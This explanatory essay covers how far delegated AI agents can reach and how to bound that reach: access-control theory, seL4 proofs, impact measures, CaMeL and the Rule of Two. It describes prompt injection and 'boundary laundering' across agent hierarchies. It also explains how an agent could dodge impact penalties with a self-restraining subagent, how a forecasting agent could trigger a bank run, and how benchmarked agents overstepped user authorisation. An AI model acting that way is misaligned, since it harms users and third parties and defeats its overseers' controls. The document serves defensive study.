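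The ruling required Air Canada to compensate a loss caused by its carelessness, so a company that had taken reasonable care might have had a defence. It did not hold that the chatbot had apparent authority or had made a contract, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. The brewers, by contrast, owed the price of the goods Humble bought, however carefully they had chosen and instructed him. Neither delegate needed permission to make a payment, because Humble created the liability by ordering goods and the chatbot did so by answering a question.

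### Forecasts that change their outcome

A forecast can change what it describes. If a bank's agent predicts that many customers will withdraw their money, some who read the prediction may withdraw theirs. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a mathematical account of such effects in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ be a forecast, or a model that produces forecasts, and let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes that follows when someone publishes or uses it. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the error of θ when the outcome is z. A forecast θ* is *performatively stable* if

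θ* ∈ argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ*).

Once people have reacted to θ*, no other forecast would fit the resulting outcomes better on average. The definition compares all forecasts against the outcomes that θ* produces.

Suppose 10% of customers would withdraw their money if the forecast were zero, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to withdrawals. The forecaster starts at 60% and updates the forecast to the latest result each week:

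1. A forecast of 60% leads to withdrawals by 40%.
2. A forecast of 40% leads to withdrawals by 30%.
3. A forecast of 30% leads to withdrawals by 25%.
4. The forecasts approach 20%, which leads to withdrawals by exactly 20% and is therefore stable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updating leads to a single stable point if outcomes do not respond too strongly to the forecast. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly outcomes respond, γ how sharply the error function curves, and β how fast its slope can change. If error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. In the example, ε is 0.5.

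If people react more strongly, more than one forecast may be stable. Suppose that 5% of customers withdraw their money when the forecast is below 50%, and 90% do so otherwise. Forecasts of 5% and 90% are then both stable. An agent with permission to publish one number can choose whether there is a run on the bank, and its forecast will be right in either case. An owner who checks only the agent's accuracy will see nothing wrong.

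Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable forecast from a *performatively optimal* one, which has the lowest error after counting its own influence on the outcome. Suppose withdrawals usually vary by three percentage points around 5% in a quiet week, but by only one point around 90% in a run. An agent rewarded for accuracy that accounts for its own influence would then do better by causing the run.

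### When translation favours the delegate

Translation usually extends what the parent can do as well. The build system runs a changed command no matter who wrote it. The brewers could have ordered cigars on credit themselves, and AISI's staff could have posted the same code. In such cases the delegate's permission list is misleading, but the subset argument still holds because the parent could have caused the same effect by the same act.

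Narrower permissions can produce broader effects when an act's effect depends on who performs it. Suppose a company lets both its director and its notary, an official who certifies documents, sign papers. The notary's permissions may be a strict subset of the director's. Yet by law, only the notary's signature can certify a document. In Goldman's terms, the notary's signing generates a further act, certifying the document, which the director's signing does not.

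Standing can have the same effect without any legal rule. An agent may have contributed good code to a project for months, while the company that runs the agent has never contributed. Both are allowed to propose changes, but the maintainers may approve the agent's after a brief look and examine the company's line by line. Humble also had his own standing, since Watteau extended credit to him and not to the brewers.

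A delegate may also have a larger audience than its parent. If customers follow the bank's agent and ignore the bank's own announcements, only the agent's forecast can start a bank run, even though both are permitted to publish on the same website. The delegate can gain followers and reputation as it works, so its advantage over the parent may grow even if neither gains a permission.

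## Computing or measuring a delegate's reach in advance

A delegate's audience, reputation and permissions can all grow after it starts work, so a system owner would like to know beforehand what the delegate could eventually do. One approach is to prove a limit from a description of the system. Another is to measure how much each act would change what the delegate can achieve, and to penalise large changes.

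### The safety question

In 1975, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *On Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a computer could predict where permissions will spread. Their model consists of Lampson's access matrix and a list of commands that change it. Each command checks that certain permissions are present and then carries out a fixed series of basic operations. There are six of these: adding or deleting a permission, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. With the following command, for example, the owner of a file lets a friend read it:

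`if "own" in A[owner, file]: add "read" to A[friend, file]`

A command *leaks* a permission if it adds the permission to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is *safe* for a permission if no sequence of commands can leak that permission.

By this definition most useful systems are unsafe, because owners may share their own files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest that before asking whether a system is safe, users should delete themselves from the matrix, along with anyone they trust not to pass the permission on. *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, objects that this also removes possible attacks from the analysis. For example, Tymshare trusted Hardy's compiler, so the analysis would leave the compiler out and miss the route to the billing file.

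### A matrix that imitates a computer

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof uses a *Turing machine*, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, the machine replaces the symbol under the head, moves the head one cell left or right, and may change its internal state.

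An access matrix can simulate this machine. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's permissions over itself record the symbol in its cell. If the head is at that cell, they also include a permission named after the machine's current state.

Suppose the machine is in state q with its head on the second cell, which holds X. Its rule for this case is to write Y, move left and enter state p. The matching command does the following:

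1. It checks that the first subject owns the second, and that the second has the permissions q and X over itself.
2. It deletes q and X from that cell of the matrix and adds Y.
3. It adds p to the first subject's permissions over itself.

| Permissions over itself | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 | Subject 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | W | X, q | Y | Z, end |
| After | W, p | Y | Y | Z, end |

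The permission "end" marks the last cell used so far. If the head moves past it, another command lengthens the tape by creating a new subject.

At most one command can run at any moment, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The permission named after the machine's final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state, so none can decide the safety of every matrix. Harrison and colleagues add that there is a particular set of commands for which no algorithm can decide the safety of every starting matrix.

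### Systems that a computer can check

Some protection systems can still be analysed, although people often take this result to mean that none can. Miller and Shapiro say in a footnote that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make safety undecidable, but that researchers have proved safety decidable for at least three systems. Harrison and colleagues had already warned against the misreading by comparing their result to one about grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can still prove that a particular grammar is unambiguous.

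The Purdue slides list what researchers know about restricted versions of the model:

| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They never delete or destroy anything | No |
| They never delete or destroy anything, and check at most two permissions each | No |
| They never create anything | Yes, but it may take very long (PSPACE-complete) |
| Each carries out only one basic operation | Yes, but it may take very long (coNP-complete) |

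If nothing can create subjects or objects, the matrix has a finite number of possible states. In the complaints example, it has three subjects, four objects and three types of permission, which gives 36 possible entries and 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible states. A computer could in principle examine them all. If an agent can create further delegates, the number of possible states is unlimited.

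When each command carries out only one operation, no command can both create a subject and give it a permission. All new subjects therefore start out identical, and the analyst needs to consider only one of them. Few real systems work this way. Even creating a file normally requires a second operation to record its owner.

Bishop and Snyder's test for information transfer runs in linear time. In 1988, Ravi Sandhu proved that safety is decidable for a large class of systems. In these systems, the rules for creating subjects are attenuating and contain no cycles, except that subjects may create others of their own type. Attenuation can therefore make a system easier to analyse, whether or not it limits effects.

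Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected two errors in the 1976 journal version of that work. One was in a proof about systems with one operation per command. The proof wrongly assumed that an analyst looking for the shortest route to a leak can ignore commands that delete permissions. Suppose a subject starts with permission r, and the system has one command that deletes r and one that adds it. The shortest leak is to delete r and then add it again, because adding r counts as a leak only if the cell lacks r just beforehand. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof without changing its conclusion.

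The other error concerned whether a permission can leak to one particular object. Harrison and colleagues tried to convert this question into their general one, but the conversion could give wrong answers, for instance if someone destroyed the object and created it again. Even a correct conversion would have shown only that solving the general question, which is undecidable, would answer the specific one. It would not have shown that the specific question is undecidable. Tripunitara and Li proved that it is undecidable by converting the general question into the specific one.

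They also proposed a definition based on whether a permission can appear in a cell that did not contain it at the start, which is closer to what most people want to know. Under this definition, deleting a permission and then restoring it is harmless. The question is still undecidable in general, even for one named subject and one named object.

### Answering "no" or "maybe"

An analyst who cannot compute exactly which outcomes a party will be able to cause can often compute a larger set that is certain to include them all. The party cannot cause any outcome outside this larger set, but may or may not be able to cause a given outcome inside it.

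Miller compares several questions that an owner might ask about whether Bob can affect a file:

| Question | How hard it is to answer | Does "no" mean that Bob cannot affect the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Does Bob have permission now? | Trivial | No, because someone may act for him |
| Will Bob ever get permission? | Intractable | No, for the same reason |
| Could Bob affect the file if every program did its worst? | Easy | Yes |
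| Could he, given what is known about some of the programs? | "Interesting" | Yes |
| Will he in fact be able to? | Intractable | Yes |

Assuming that every program will do its worst produces many false alarms. Suppose Bob can use a file only through a caretaker, the forwarder with a switch described earlier, and the switch is off. Bob still has permission to call the forwarder, and the forwarder still has permission to use the file, so an analysis of permissions alone concludes that Bob might be able to use it. But the forwarder's few lines of code show that it passes nothing on while the switch is off, so Bob can't use the file unless someone turns the switch back on. Miller reports that some researchers, relying on analyses that ignored such code, concluded that capability systems could not revoke access at all.

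*Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (Spiessens, 2007) presents SCOLLAR, a tool for this kind of analysis. The programmer describes what each program might do, and SCOLLAR checks whether those descriptions guarantee a safety property. It can also start from the property and list different ways to restrict the trusted programs so that the property is guaranteed and the programs can still do their jobs.

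An owner can rarely give SCOLLAR a useful description of an AI agent, because nobody can read a language model as they would read the forwarder and derive firm limits on what it will write. The cautious assumption is that the agent may do anything its permissions allow, so any further limits must come from what is known about the programs around it. In the complaints example, suppose the copying program publishes only files marked "approved", and the storage software never lets the delegate or the assistant mark a file. If nobody else marks the delegate's files either, the delegate cannot publish the records by this route, however it behaves.

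Miller's bounds leave out covert and side channels, so even a "no" covers only effects that travel through the system's official connections.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The forwarder's code is short, but an operating system usually has millions of lines. A *microkernel* keeps the part that enforces permissions small and runs almost everything else as ordinary programs. The best-known mathematically verified microkernel is seL4.

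In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved that a running program can change only what the system's policy lets it change (*integrity*) and that its permissions cannot spread beyond the policy (*authority confinement*). The policy is a graph that groups programs and objects into components and shows what each component may do to the others. The proof is about 10,500 lines long, and software checks every step.

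Sewell and colleagues illustrate the result with a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks without letting information pass between them. A router running a full copy of Linux carries the data, and a small manager program shuts it down and starts a new one whenever the user switches networks. Because of the theorem, no one has to examine the router's millions of lines of code to know the limits on what it can change. The theorem does not cover the manager, which has access to both networks and could connect them, so someone has to verify the manager's code separately.

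Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, extended the work from limits on changing data to limits on learning it. They proved a variant of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. The proof assumes that all programs running on the kernel are malicious, cooperate with each other, and know all the code in the system. Even then, the programs cannot pass information between partitions (isolated groups of programs) except where the policy allows it.

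Work on the proof uncovered channels that surprised people who had known seL4 for years. One arises because the kernel deletes an object when someone deletes the last capability for it. The effect of deleting a capability therefore depends on whether another partition also has one, so the deletion can reveal something about that partition. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring whoever sets up the system to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions. No program can delete the spare, so no partition ever deletes the last capability.

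The proof also requires that devices not write directly to memory, and that programs check devices for new data, because the kernel will not notify them. It assumes that the hardware works as specified and that the compiler translates the C code correctly. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that a further proof removes the assumption about the compiler on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. On other processors, users have to trust a compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which Heiser (2026) thinks is likely to have bugs. According to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, the company Proofcraft has extended the information-flow result to newer hardware by finishing the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

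Timing is the largest omission. In the version that Murray and colleagues verified, a program could delay the next program's start by making a request to the kernel just before its own turn ended. A partition could also affect another's speed through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory they share. *Time Protection* (2018) considered isolation solved for memory but not for time. Work on a proof for timing continues. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) explains that this work relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, because the kernel cannot prevent leaks through parts of the processor it cannot control.

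A proof about the kernel also does not show that the policy is good. Suppose the complaints system ran on seL4, with a policy that let the delegate write to the shared folder and the copying program read it. The kernel would enforce that policy correctly, and the copying program would still put the customer records on the website by morning.

### Secure parts that leak when connected

An owner cannot always save work by proving each agent secure separately and then connecting them, because the combined system may not be secure. In *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (1988), Daryl McCullough studied a version of noninterference for systems that behave partly at random, and showed that two systems can each satisfy it even though their combination does not.

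In a simplified version of his example, two programs, A and B, handle secret messages. When a stop signal arrives, each publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Each program also sends a random number of messages, which is as likely to be odd as even. Neither announcement on its own reveals anything about the messages the program received, because the random messages hide them.

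Now connect the programs so that each sends its messages only to the other. A also receives messages from outside.

1. Eight messages pass between A and B, and both programs count all eight.
2. A receives three messages from outside, so its total is eleven.
3. A announces "odd" and B announces "even".
4. An observer who sees both announcements knows that the number of messages from outside was odd.

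Both totals include the same random messages, which cancel out when the observer compares the announcements, so they no longer hide anything. The two delegates that each published a harmless digit leaked a PIN in much the same way.

McCullough proposed a stricter property, *restrictiveness*, which does hold for a system built by connecting systems that have it. An owner who combines agents from two suppliers therefore needs to know which property each supplier proved. The seL4 proof avoids this difficulty by treating the kernel and all its partitions as one system.

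### Penalising effects instead of acts

Most companies have no complete model of their systems on which to base a proof. An alternative is to use *impact measures*. The designer gives the agent a score for doing its task and subtracts a penalty for changing its environment too much along the way, rather than listing forbidden acts.

*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making situations harder or impossible to reach. The measure compares the current state x with a baseline state b, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Let R(x, y) be how easily the agent can get from x to y, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediately. If there are N possible states, the penalty is

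d(x, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(0, R(b, y) − R(x, y)),

where the sum covers every state y.

For example, suppose a robot stands in the top left square of this grid and has to reach the top right:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Vase | Goal |
| empty | empty | empty |

The direct route takes two moves and breaks the vase. The detour along the bottom row takes four. The robot earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each move, so without any other penalty it scores 0.8 on the direct route and 0.6 on the detour.

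There are 11 states, because the robot can be in any of the five squares without the vase while the vase is intact, and in any of the six once it is broken. To keep the arithmetic simple, let R be 1 for any state the robot can eventually reach. Before the vase breaks, the robot can reach all 11 states, but afterwards it can reach only six, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. If the designer subtracts this once at the end, the direct route scores 0.35 and the robot takes the detour.

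Nobody had to tell the robot that vases matter. But relative reachability counts only losses, and an owner worried about a delegate's reach is at least as concerned about gains. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli set out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), counts both. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, which the agent is not supposed to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could do at goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The penalty is

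Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

with the sum covering every auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues divide this by a scaling factor and multiply it by a weight that determines how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to photograph the intact vase and to enter a locked store-room, each worth 1 point.

| Action | Could it photograph the vase? | Could it enter the store-room? | Attainable utility penalty | Does relative reachability penalise it? |
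|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Break the vase | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Pick up the key | 1 | 1 | 1 | No, if the robot can put the key back |

Turner and colleagues found that in several small grid worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to stop agents from causing side effects such as pushing a box into a corner where it would get stuck.

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with objects on a conveyor belt.

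| The agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | It stops a customer from eating sushi off the belt, because eating it would change the world. |
| The world in which it had never acted | It earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then puts the vase back to break as it would have done anyway. |
| The world in which it does nothing at this moment | It ignores later effects of what it has already done, unless the measure predicts them at the time of the act. |

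### The subagent loophole

Both measures depend on what the agent itself could achieve. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in a series of posts, including *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), that an agent may avoid the penalty by building a helper, or *subagent*, and restraining itself.

Suppose a warehouse robot's task is to tidy the yard, and its designer has chosen moving parcels as the only auxiliary goal. The robot can move 10 parcels a day and could build a helper that moves 40.

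1. If the helper would obey any order, the robot could now get 50 parcels moved a day. Building the helper would therefore bring a penalty of 40.
2. The robot instead designs the helper to tidy the yard and take no further orders.
3. A tidier yard would let the robot move 15 parcels a day, which would still bring a penalty of 5. So the robot also designs the helper to get in its way just enough to keep it at ten.
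4. The robot could move ten parcels a day without the helper and can move ten with it, so the penalty is zero.

The robot and the helper can now tidy far more than the robot could alone, and nothing limits the helper's effects. If the measure compares each of the robot's acts with doing nothing at that moment, the robot isn't penalized for the helper's later work either, because the helper would carry on whether or not the robot acted.

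Under relative reachability, the robot doesn't need to restrain itself to avoid a penalty for having an obedient helper. The measure does not count gains in what the robot can reach, so the helper adds no penalty unless it makes some state harder for the robot to reach.

The trick may be difficult in practice. A half-built helper might already change what the robot could do, and with many auxiliary goals the robot would have to keep its ability to achieve each one unchanged. But a capable agent would have a strong incentive to find a way, because it would still be rewarded for the task.

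The obvious fix is to count the helper's abilities as the robot's own, but this requires a way to identify helpers, which may be hard. The robot might alter an existing program, pay a person, or leave public instructions for other agents, as one agent did in AISI's tests. Counting everyone's abilities would avoid this problem, but that group would include the company's whole staff and could already do nearly everything the helper can, so the helper would barely change the total. A ban on building helpers would also require defining a helper, and it would rule out delegation that the owner wants.

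Turner has suggested using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, so that the agent is penalized for becoming much better able to achieve it. This penalty would apply to the helper, which exists to tidy the yard. But fetching a broom also makes the robot better at tidying, so the designer would need a penalty weight that allows brooms and discourages helpers. If the helper were only slightly more useful than a broom, there might be no such weight.

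A measure could also compare states of the world regardless of what the agent can do. If the yard changes drastically, the penalty is the same whoever changed it. Armstrong distinguishes such measures from those that refer to a particular agent. The designer doesn't have to define who counts as a helper, but does have to specify which changes matter. A powerful helper that has not yet done anything may also have little effect on the penalty. Detecting it in time would require the measure to include a prediction of what the helper will do.

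### Proof and measurement compared

The complaints example shows that a proof requires the owner to supply a complete model. A search will find the leak if the model includes the copying program, without anyone having to decide in advance that customers' addresses matter more than other data. Without that program in the model, a valid proof may still reach a false conclusion.

An impact measure needs a baseline and a list of what matters. After the delegate writes the customer records to the folder, it can still do nearly everything it could do before, so most auxiliary goals would show no change. A goal of keeping the addresses private would show a change, because the delegate could no longer achieve it once the website had published them. But the software that calculates the penalty would have to predict the nightly copy when the delegate asks to write the file. That prediction requires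 information about the copying program, which the proof also required.

The two approaches also make different kinds of mistakes. A conservative proof overestimates what a delegate can do, so it may block useful work, but if the model is right, the delegate cannot cause any effect the proof rules out. An impact measure can penalise harmless changes and miss harmful ones that its goals do not reflect.

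Testing a delegate on a copy of the system usually underestimates its reach, because a delegate with too little skill or too small a token budget may fail to publish the records in a hundred runs even though a route exists. A single run that publishes them proves that the delegate can do it. An owner can therefore use tests to find routes that the model left out, but needs a proof to rule a route out.

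## Limiting what AI agents can bring about

An owner who finds a way that a delegate could leak information can prevent the leak in several ways. Removing one of the delegate's permissions is often a poor choice, because the delegate may need it. The complaints delegate, for example, has to read records and write to the folder to do its job. The owner can instead control which text may influence the delegate's plan, which kinds of access it may combine, who receives what it writes, and which actions need a person's approval.

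### Separating reading from acting

An outsider who plants instructions in a complaint needs the agent to adopt them as part of its plan. *CaMeL*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, prevents this with two language models, an idea it takes from the programmer Simon Willison. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design. A *privileged model* sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing that the tools return. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the complaints task, the program might be

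```
complaints = read_records("complaints")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", complaints)
write_file("shared/summary.txt", summary)
```

The *quarantined model* reads the complaints but has no tools. If a complaint contains an instruction to email the records to a stranger, this model may write something odd in the summary, but it can't add an email step to the program. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check this information against the owner's policies and refuse, for example, to send private data to someone who may not read it.

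The agent's permissions stay the same, but whoever wrote the complaint can bring about much less through the agent. The design also supports the subset argument's assumption that a parent could find any plan its delegate could find. The delegate's plan now exists as a short program before any tool runs, so the parent can read it and could carry it out itself.

Some routes remain. A program may contain branches, and the data can determine which one runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. A fake button can lead such an agent down a dangerous path already in its plan, an attack the paper calls *branch steering*. The labels also depend on what the owner knows. A policy could keep customer records out of the shared folder if the owner had recorded that the website's visitors can read that folder. But an owner who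 knew that would probably have switched off the copying program already.

### Secure agents that leak together

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents to test whether the protection still holds when one agent delegates to another. In a database of job applicants, they planted an instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

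1. The user tells a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all the applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service.
2. The coordinator's program gets the records from a database agent. Neither agent's privileged model sees them.
3. The coordinator's quarantined model summarises the records, and the planted instruction survives in the summary.
4. The coordinator's program pastes the summary into its request to a notification agent.
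5. The notification agent treats the whole request as its user's words. Its privileged model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the outsider.

Each agent kept its own plan free of anything its tools returned, but the system as a whole did not. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that at least one request will cause it in any hierarchy of two or more such agents, provided that one of the tools returns untrusted data and the agents can pass on what their tools return. The proof doesn't show how often ordinary requests cause it.

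One remedy, *multi-CaMeL*, splits every request to a delegate into a plain-language message and a separate set of variables that carry the data. The delegate's privileged model sees the message but not the data. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output. Data also keeps its labels when it passes between agents, so a policy about private records applies to the delegate as well as the parent. The subset argument depends on limits of this kind passing to the delegate.

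To test the remedy, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the AgentDojo benchmark by dividing its tools among several agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacks on each model under each arrangement.

| Attacks that succeed | No CaMeL | CaMeL for each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
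| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the separately protected agents used boundary laundering. The two strongest models resisted nearly everything without any protection, so the test shows little benefit for them. However, the attacks were fixed in advance. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) discusses a study of 12 other defences in which attackers could adapt and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Those defences mostly relied on a model or filter to recognise or resist the attack. CaMeL's separation does not, which is a better reason to trust it than the zeros in the table.

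The separation makes agents less useful, because the privileged model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. On AssetOpsBench, where a coordinator assigns professional tasks to four specialist agents, protecting each agent separately lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These tests used no data policies, which would probably block some legitimate tasks too.

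Other systems that track data face a similar trade-off. In *APPA* (2026), none of 720 attacks succeeded, and the system completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks. Matched versions with the controls open completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tracks capabilities through a programming language's type system, without using two models, and its task success is comparable to CaMeL's. The one attack that counted as successful against it planted a recommendation for hotel B in hotel A's reviews. The agent booked hotel A, as its user had asked, and quoted the reviews, which the policy allowed.

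### Checking the whole plan

A program written in advance can also be wrong without any attacker, and CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, as the program runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the entire program before the first call. It converts the program into a finite set of states and labels each state with the tools called so far and the source of the data. Software called a model checker then tests every possible path through these states against rules written in temporal logic.

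Suppose a plan reads messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends a message to that address. One of CaMeLoT's policies is

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted).

AG means "in every state on every path". The address came from untrusted messages, so the checker would reject the plan and return the path that breaks the rule. The privileged model can use that path to write a better plan.

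CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens. For example, an agent that opens an incident ticket must later close it. A monitor like Schneider's can't enforce this by blocking a step, because an agent that hasn't closed the ticket yet may still do so.

The checker treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject plans that are safe in practice. It also checks only what is in the plan. The complaints program has no step that publishes anything, so it would pass unless there were a rule about who can read the folder.

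### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Many owners can't rebuild their agents around two models. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers them a simpler rule, which is never to let an agent combine access to private data, exposure to content that strangers can influence, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all three. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks inadequate, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

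Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to harms other than theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change the state of something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta works through several designs, and the table compares them with the complaints delegate.

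| Agent | [A] Untrustworthy input | [B] Sensitive access | [C] Changes or communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Yes | Yes | Only with confirmation, or to trusted web addresses |
| Web researcher | Yes | No, it runs in an isolated browser | Yes |
| Internal coder | No, a filter admits only trusted authors | Yes | Yes |
| Complaints delegate | Yes, customers wrote the complaints | Yes | Yes, it writes to the folder |

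The last row shows an advantage of Meta's version. Someone who checked the complaints delegate against Willison's three features could easily approve it, because it has no email or web access. Under Meta's rule, writing to a folder is a change of state, so the delegate has all three properties and needs supervision, even if nobody knows about the nightly copy.

Willison liked the extension but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can't alter anything that matters to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers most of the objection, but not the part about harm to other people. The open-source project that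 AISI's agent tried to corrupt mattered a great deal to its maintainers but was not a sensitive system for AISI. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

The rule also has to apply to the combined properties of all the delegates on a task. In the attack on the job applicants' data, an owner could have approved the database agent as having only [A] and [B], since it only read data, and the notification agent as having only [C], even though together they had all three. If the owner counts properties across all the agents working on a task, as a shared budget counts their spending, splitting the task no longer gets around the rule.

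Meta gives no measurements of how well the rule works or how many tasks it prevents. It expects the rule to suit some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve anything.

### Removing listeners and deputies

Willison considers outside communication the easiest of the trifecta's three parts to remove without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* for ChatGPT, available since June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison approves of it because ordinary software enforces the limits, so an attacker can't remove them by manipulating the model. Planted text may still make ChatGPT's answers wrong. OpenAI's head of security says the mode lacks some functions and suits people at elevated risk, so most users presumably won't use it.

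The same approach works inside a company, which can switch off the copying program or move the delegate off a machine shared with strangers. If the publishing program accepts files only from the delegate's account, retiring that program also removes an advantage the delegate has over its parent. Bishop and Snyder's search or an influence graph can help the owner find which programs to change.

This may disrupt other people's work, since someone probably relies on the nightly copy. A list of approved destinations is less disruptive but can look safer than it is. If the list includes a public file-sharing site, anyone with an account there can receive data sent through it.

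An owner can remove only the programs and connections it controls. A company can switch off its own copying program, but it can't stop a supplier's agent from acting on an email. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. They warn that some failures between agents are beyond any single organisation's controls.

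### Declaring what the task allows

A *declared task limit* ties a delegate's permissions to a particular job. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats delegation as a contract whose conditions the system checks at each request. An employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent is inside the company's network, or let it edit proposals but not budgets. Ibrahim and Li prefer limits on resources to lists of permitted actions, because agents can come up with actions that nobody listed.

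The system also checks the chain of delegation behind a request, which matters when a service's response depends on who is asking. If the publishing program checked that the assistant could publish too, and refused otherwise, the delegate's account would no longer give it an advantage over the assistant. The subset argument's assumption that an act has the same effect whoever performs it would then hold for that service.

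Ibrahim and Li prove that their rules work as specified and measure how much the rules slow the system, but a correct rule can still be too coarse. Two of the attacks that got through in Muruaga's tests changed a scheduled bank payment during a task that also required writing. A limit that permitted writing couldn't separate the attack from the task, but one that named the payment, recipient and amount could. Somebody would have to define such a limit for every task, and an agent would have to stop whenever the limit was too narrow.

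### Agents that exceed their authorisation

Most users state limits in ordinary language, if they state any. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents keep to them. To build their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, Zhang and colleagues turned 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into tasks, then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks in all.

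Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the instruction does not authorise. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, although the user had not authorised it to post.

The test environment leaves such actions open by design. If the system's rules let an agent delete files, it can do so even when the user asked only for advice on what to delete. AuthorizationBench therefore measures a gap between permission and authorisation, not the gap between permission and reach. An agent that can affect only one mailbox may still delete an email its user wanted to keep. Conversely, the complaints delegate could do exactly what its user asked, and the nightly copy would still publish an internal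 summary.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort. They tested each of these eight settings in three *harnesses*, programs that connect a model to its tools and run it step by step. They ran every task once in each of the 24 configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs.

Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the results. To check its verdicts, a person labelled 100 runs without seeing them, and agreed with the model on completion in all 100 and on authorisation in 97. Two people also reviewed a sample of 35 tasks. One judged 94.3% of them well designed, and the other 100%.

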